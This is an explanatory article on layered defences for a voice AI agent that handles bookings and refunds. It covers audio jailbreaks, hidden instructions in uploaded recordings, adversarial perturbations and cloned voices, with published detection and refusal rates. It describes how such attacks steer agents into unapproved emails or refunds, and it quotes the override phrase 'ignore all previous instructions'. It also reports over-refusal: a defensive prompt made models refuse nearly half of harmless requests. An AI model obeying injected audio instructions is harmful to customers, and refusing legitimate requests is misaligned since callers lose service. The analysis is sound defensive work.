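Suppose a travel company runs a voice agent that can look up bookings, send emails and issue refunds. A customer calls about a cancelled trip and, during the call, uses the company's app to upload a voice message from the hotel. The agent's speech language model takes in both the call and the message as audio.

The company can start with checks that need no audio analysis, such as sending a one-time code to the customer's registered phone and limiting how often an account can retry after a failed check. These stop an impostor who has only a clone of the customer's voice, but not a genuine customer who wants to jailbreak the model or a hotel message that somebody has tampered with. Checking the caller against a stored voiceprint may also be impractical. Liu and colleagues designed their defence to work without voiceprints because many agents serve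 passing or multiple users.

A countermeasure should check the audio next, before the company adds noise or converts the file, because processing can change the countermeasure's scores. It may catch the cloned voice, but it would probably accept a perturbed message from a real hotel employee. The company can then add faint noise to the copy that goes to the language model. The noise may break an optimised perturbation, but it leaves spoken words intact.

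The fourth layer is a transcript with a text filter. It can catch openly harmful requests and any injected instruction that the speech recogniser picks up. In OpenAI's Realtime interface the transcript may arrive too late, but OpenAI's developer guide, *Building Voice Agents*, describes turning off automatic responses and starting each one only after the input has passed moderation. The caller has to wait for that check, and *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that transcription and text moderation together take 250 to 320 milliseconds. Holding back a reply is also harder with a model such as GPT-Live, which has no clearly defined turns.

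A second speech recogniser could provide another check. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared transcripts from different recognisers and detected attacks with 99.88% accuracy, because an attack on one recogniser rarely fooled the others. The paper warned that future attacks might transfer between recognisers. Comparing transcripts could also miss attacks aimed at a speech language model, because these may leave every recogniser's transcript unchanged.

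An audio guard model classifies the sound directly, without using a transcript. VoiceSHIELD-Small, an open example from the company Emvo, uses Whisper's encoder to turn up to 30 seconds of audio into 1,500 vectors. It averages them and passes the result to a small network, which estimates the probability that the speech is malicious. This takes 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics processor.

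Ranjan and colleagues consider the averaging an advantage because malicious intent usually runs through a whole utterance. The averaging could be a weakness against hidden instructions, because three seconds of hostile speech in a 30-second hotel message would make up only a tenth of the average. The model also cuts off anything after 30 seconds, so the company would have to check longer recordings in pieces.

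If the company hosts the speech language model itself, it can also monitor the model's internal activations. In their frequency audit of AdvWave-P, Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these activations. It separated clean from perturbed recordings perfectly at every layer they sampled in Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni. But the test used only 50 prompts and one type of attack, and the classifier detects the perturbation whether or not the jailbreak succeeds.

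Once the agent starts to answer, an output filter can check its words. By default, OpenAI's software runs the developer's output checks on the transcript of the agent's speech after every 100 characters. The text usually appears faster than the voice speaks it, so the filter can often cut off a harmful answer before the caller hears it. The filter works regardless of how the attack reached the agent, but it can miss a harmful tool call.

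### Confirmation before the agent acts

The last layer limits what the agent can do. OpenAI's guide to prompting voice models recommends different defaults for different tools. The agent can make a low-risk lookup as soon as the request is clear. It should draft or summarise a message before sending it, and confirm the amount, target and consequence of a payment before making it.

Prompting the model to ask for confirmation is not enough, because an attack that controls the model's behaviour may also make it skip the question. Confirmation is more reliable when ordinary software enforces it. In OpenAI's kit, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval, and the program then waits for the application to approve or reject the call before running the tool. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* distinguishes automatic checks from a review step, where a person or a policy decides whether a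 sensitive action goes ahead.

Developers can accidentally undo this protection. The kit lets one approval cover every later call to the same tool in a session. If the customer approved one email that way, an injected instruction could make the agent send another without asking the customer.

OpenAI also suggests letting a server handle sensitive actions. In its refund example, the voice agent forwards the request and the conversation history to a separate model, which evaluates the refund. This could expose some hidden instructions. If a perturbation steered the voice agent but did not show up in the transcript, the second model would receive a refund request with no matching request in the conversation history. The protection is imperfect because the transcript only roughly reflects what the voice agent heard.

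Who confirms an action also matters. If the hotel's message contains a hidden instruction, the customer can refuse the unexpected action. But an impostor with a cloned voice would say yes, so the agent has to send the confirmation request to the real customer's phone or app.

The table shows how three attacks might fare against each layer. Its entries are judgements based on separate studies, since nobody appears to have tested all the layers together.

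| Layer | Customer reads a role-play jailbreak aloud | Hidden instruction in a real person's message | Impostor with a cloned voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller and channel checks | No | No | Yes, if the impostor lacks the customer's phone or password |
| Countermeasure | No | Probably not | Sometimes |
| Added noise | No | Sometimes | No |
| Transcript and text filter | Sometimes | Only if the recogniser transcribes the instruction | Only if the request sounds suspicious |
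| Audio guard model | Sometimes | Unknown for optimised perturbations | Only if the request sounds suspicious |
| Monitor of the model's internals | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Output filter | Yes, if it recognises the answer as harmful | Only if the agent's words reveal the action | No |
| Tool limits and confirmation | Only if the jailbreak leads to an action | Yes, if the customer has to confirm | Yes, if the real customer has to confirm |

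The countermeasure helps most in the last column, so it is useful to a bank or travel company worried about impostors, even if it does little against adversarial audio.

### OpenAI's published safeguards

GPT-Live combines several of these layers. OpenAI says it trained the model to respond safely and also runs the live checks on inputs and outputs. Those checks can interrupt or steer a response, trigger a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or end the call. Repeated abuse can lead to degraded service or action against the account.

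OpenAI also limited what the model could do. At launch in July 2026, GPT-Live could not run code and had little access to tools except through the models it delegates work to, which have their own safeguards. OpenAI said it would reassess the cybersecurity protections before enabling more tools. These limits matter more as the model spreads to other companies' products. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, from September 2026, offers the model to developers with support for telephone calls and lets it delegate actions to the tools they connect.

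OpenAI had people attack the models with the system-level safeguards switched off, and the attacks included audio perturbations. This is a good test of what the model can withstand by itself. OpenAI reports that later rounds confirmed its fixes for the problems it had found, but the system card doesn't give success rates for the perturbations or show how much protection each outer layer adds. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a newer card for GPT-Live-1.1.

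### A guard and a defensive prompt on ten models

Feng and colleagues provide some of the missing numbers for open models. They tested VoiceSHIELD-Small (which they call VoiceShield) and a defensive prompt on the ten speech language models described earlier, against the same five attacks. If VoiceShield flagged a request, the system returned a fixed refusal without running the language model. The defensive prompt instructed the model to answer harmless requests normally, including educational or fictional ones about sensitive topics, and to refuse operational help with harmful acts.

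The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests, and how often they refused harmless ones.

| Requests | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no attack | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Harmful, known jailbreak wording | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Harmful, story or role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful, buried among harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
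| Harmful, 20 versions in different voices and languages | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Harmful, 20 versions with ordinary audio processing | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Average over all harmful requests | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The published averages include the plain requests in the first row. Over the five attacks alone, the success rate fell from 28.0% to 19.0% with VoiceShield and to 7.7% with the prompt.

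VoiceShield stopped nearly all attacks that used known jailbreak wording but had little effect on the attack that varied the voice and language. Its training data probably explain much of this difference. Ranjan and colleagues trained it to recognise attempts to manipulate a voice agent, such as "ignore all previous instructions" or a demand for a password. Jailbreak prompts often contain such phrases, but a plainly worded harmful request may not. They also trained it only on English and say it won't work reliably in other languages. In Feng and colleagues' test, about 86% of the recordings for the voice-and-language attack were in nine other languages.

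The defensive prompt gave much broader protection, but the models then refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Voxtral Small refused 51% of them, up from 1%. The prompt also made some attacks more effective. On Voxtral Small, attacks that buried the harmful request among harmless material succeeded 50% of the time, up from 39%. A developer would therefore have to test the prompt on the specific model they use.

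VoiceShield's results show that a developer's own test can be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. In Ranjan and colleagues' test, it missed 7 of 300 malicious clips and wrongly flagged one of 647 harmless ones, a false rejection rate of 0.15%. In Feng and colleagues' test, adding it raised the average refusal rate by 13.6 percentage points, so it must have wrongly blocked at least about that share of harmless requests.

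The two tests used very different harmless requests. Ranjan and colleagues used studio recordings of actors making requests such as setting a timer or asking about the weather. Feng and colleagues' set includes requests that mention sensitive subjects, such as a story about a character who uses heroin. Callers with everyday questions would probably get fewer refusals than in that test, but callers to a service that discusses medicine, crime or security might get many. Ranjan and colleagues recommend the guard only as one layer among several.

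VoiceShield added 0.136 seconds to each check. When all ten models refused a request, the average total time fell from 2.8 to 2.0 seconds, because a blocked request never reached the language model. When all ten answered, it rose from 6.3 to 6.6 seconds. These totals include the time an automatic judge took to grade each reply, which a real service would not need. With the defensive prompt, the time for answered requests was 4.5 seconds, but this figure comes from the only two requests that all ten models still answered.

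Attackers needed about 75 seconds to prepare and test 20 versions of a request in different voices and languages, compared with 12 seconds for a single role-play prompt. Limiting failed attempts could make the 20-version attack much less effective, but it would do little about a role-play prompt that works the first time.

The experiment leaves gaps that matter for a layered design. It did not test the guard and the prompt together, and it included no optimised perturbations or hidden instructions. All the speech was synthetic, and none of the models was a commercial voice service.

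### Ten attacks in 100,000 calls

Attacks on a real service may be much rarer than the one in a thousand assumed earlier. Suppose the travel company receives 100,000 calls a day, of which 10 are attacks. Suppose also that its detector catches 61% of attacks and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless calls, roughly the rates a monitor achieved under favourable conditions in the audit of AASIST.

- Attacks caught: 10 × 0.61 ≈ 6
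- Harmless calls blocked: 99,990 × 0.05 ≈ 5,000

Only about one blocked call in 820 would be an attack. For half of the blocked calls to be attacks, the false rejection rate would have to fall to about 0.006%, or one harmless call in 16,400. To be 95% confident that a detector's rate was that low, the company would have to test it on about 49,000 harmless calls without a single false rejection, far more than the 647 harmless clips in Ranjan and colleagues' test set.

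VoiceShield would block about 150 harmless calls a day at an error rate of 0.15%, but about 13,600 at the rate implied by Feng and colleagues' test. The second figure is too high for ordinary travel questions, but because the two differ so much, the company should measure false rejections on its own callers before switching on a guard.

The rates above apply to whole calls. If the detector checked every turn in a ten-turn conversation and wrongly rejected each one with 5% probability, about 40% of harmless callers would trigger it at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). This assumes the errors are independent, but a caller with a noisy line might trigger it repeatedly while others never do.

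### When two layers miss the same attack

Suppose now that the company uses two layers, each of which misses 40% of attacks and falsely rejects 2% of harmless calls. It blocks a call if either layer raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are:

- Missed attacks: 0.40 × 0.40 = 16%
- False rejections: 1 − (0.98 × 0.98) ≈ 4%

If both layers miss exactly the same attacks, adding the second still leaves 40% undetected. The company could also block a call only when both layers flag it. The next table shows the results of each arrangement for the 100,000 calls.

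| Arrangement | Attacks stopped out of 10 | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 6.0 | 2,000 |
| Either alarm blocks, errors independent | 8.4 | 3,960 |
| Either alarm blocks, both miss the same attacks | 6.0 | 2,000 to 3,960 |
| Both must agree, errors independent | 3.6 | 40 |

Blocking an input only when both layers flag it greatly reduces false rejections, but an attacker then has to get past only one layer. Liu and colleagues' defence against overlapping instructions likewise blocks an input only if the second voice is loud enough, seems to belong to a different speaker and contains meaningful words. It cut the average success rate of their ten attacks from 49% to 14%, but ultrasonic commands of the DolphinAttack type still succeeded 34% of the time. Liu and colleagues warn that the method is also less reliable if the attacker replays or clones the user's own voice, which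 defeats the speaker check.

The defence's three conditions can all be wrong at once even without an attacker. The defence blocked no more than 1.5% of harmless instructions against the background noise of a station, street, bus or park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room with several people talking. A colleague's ordinary speech can meet all three conditions, so requiring them to agree does little to prevent false rejections in a busy meeting.

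Feng and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how well the guard and the prompt would work together. If each reduced attacks by the same proportion as it did alone, role-play attacks would succeed about 4% of the time, down from 9.7% with the prompt alone. The success rate of the attack that varied voice and language would fall only from 9.8% to 9.4%, because the guard hardly affects it. The models would refuse about 55% of the harmless requests. These estimates assume the two defences act independently, so the real figures could be better or worse.

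That assumption is especially unsafe against an adaptive attacker. The 16% figure describes attacks chosen without regard to the layers. An attacker who knows about them can search for a recording that passes both and reuse it. If the attacker finds one, the miss rate on a test set is no longer a good measure of the risk.

The layers may also share parts. For example, VoiceSHIELD-Small and Voxtral both have encoders based on Whisper's. A perturbation that changes the output of this type of encoder might steer Voxtral and mislead VoiceSHIELD-Small at the same time. Nobody seems to have tested this pair, but attacks on deepfake detectors transfer more easily between systems with the same pretraining.

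A role-play jailbreak read aloud doesn't need such a search, and a second countermeasure would not help against it. The company would do better to combine layers that use different information. For example, it could pair an audio check with a rule that refunds go only to the original payment card, since an attacker can't change that rule by altering the sound.

To find out what its layers achieve together, the company would have to run them all on the same attacks, count the ones that pass every layer, and then repeat the test with adaptive attacks. Multiplying the published miss rates would take much less work, but it could make the system look far safer than it is.

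### Responses milder than blocking

A false alarm does less harm if the agent responds with a question. If each of the 5,000 daily false alarms added a ten-second question to the call, the questions would take about 14 hours of callers' time a day in total, but every caller could still use the service. The company could reserve blocking for cases where several kinds of evidence point to an attack.

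Asking the customer to repeat a request is useful for live speech. OpenAI's prompting guide says the agent should ask for clarification when audio is noisy, cut off or ambiguous, and should not guess or call tools. If an attacker had overlaid an instruction on the customer's words, the repeated request might not contain it. Asking again doesn't help with an uploaded file, because the customer would send the same file.

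Withholding the agent's tools is a better response to a suspicious file. For the rest of the conversation, the agent could still summarise the hotel's message but could not send emails or issue refunds without approval. This limits what a hidden instruction can do, though the summary could still be false. Withholding tools does little against a jailbreak that seeks forbidden information, so the output filter has to deal with that.

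Ranjan and colleagues suggest sending borderline scores to a human reviewer. That could work for a small number of large payments, but not for thousands of false alarms a day. Liu and colleagues propose asking the user to confirm that they requested an action, and acknowledge that this makes the agent less convenient. People who face such questions all day may also start to approve actions without listening.

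These burdens fall mainly on people who speak through synthetic voices. The countermeasure in the earlier example flags 95% of synthetic speech and 5% of natural speech. If each alarm led to an extra check, someone who calls once a week with a speech-generating device would face about 49 checks a year, compared with two or three for someone with a natural voice. Asking the caller to repeat the request would not help, because the device would produce the same kind of voice again.

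Watermarks could help a little. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), supported GPT-Live audio has carried a watermark since July 31, and other organisations can check for it automatically. If the watermark survives the phone line, the travel company could use it to recognise a customer's AI assistant. But a watermark shows only which system produced the voice. An attacker could use the same system, and many speech-generating devices use other synthesisers.

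The company could instead treat a synthetic voice as a reason to protect particular actions, but never as enough reason on its own to refuse a call. A caller using a speech-generating device could then ask about a booking like anyone else. Every caller who wanted a refund would confirm it in the app or by text message, so nobody would have to prove that their voice was human.
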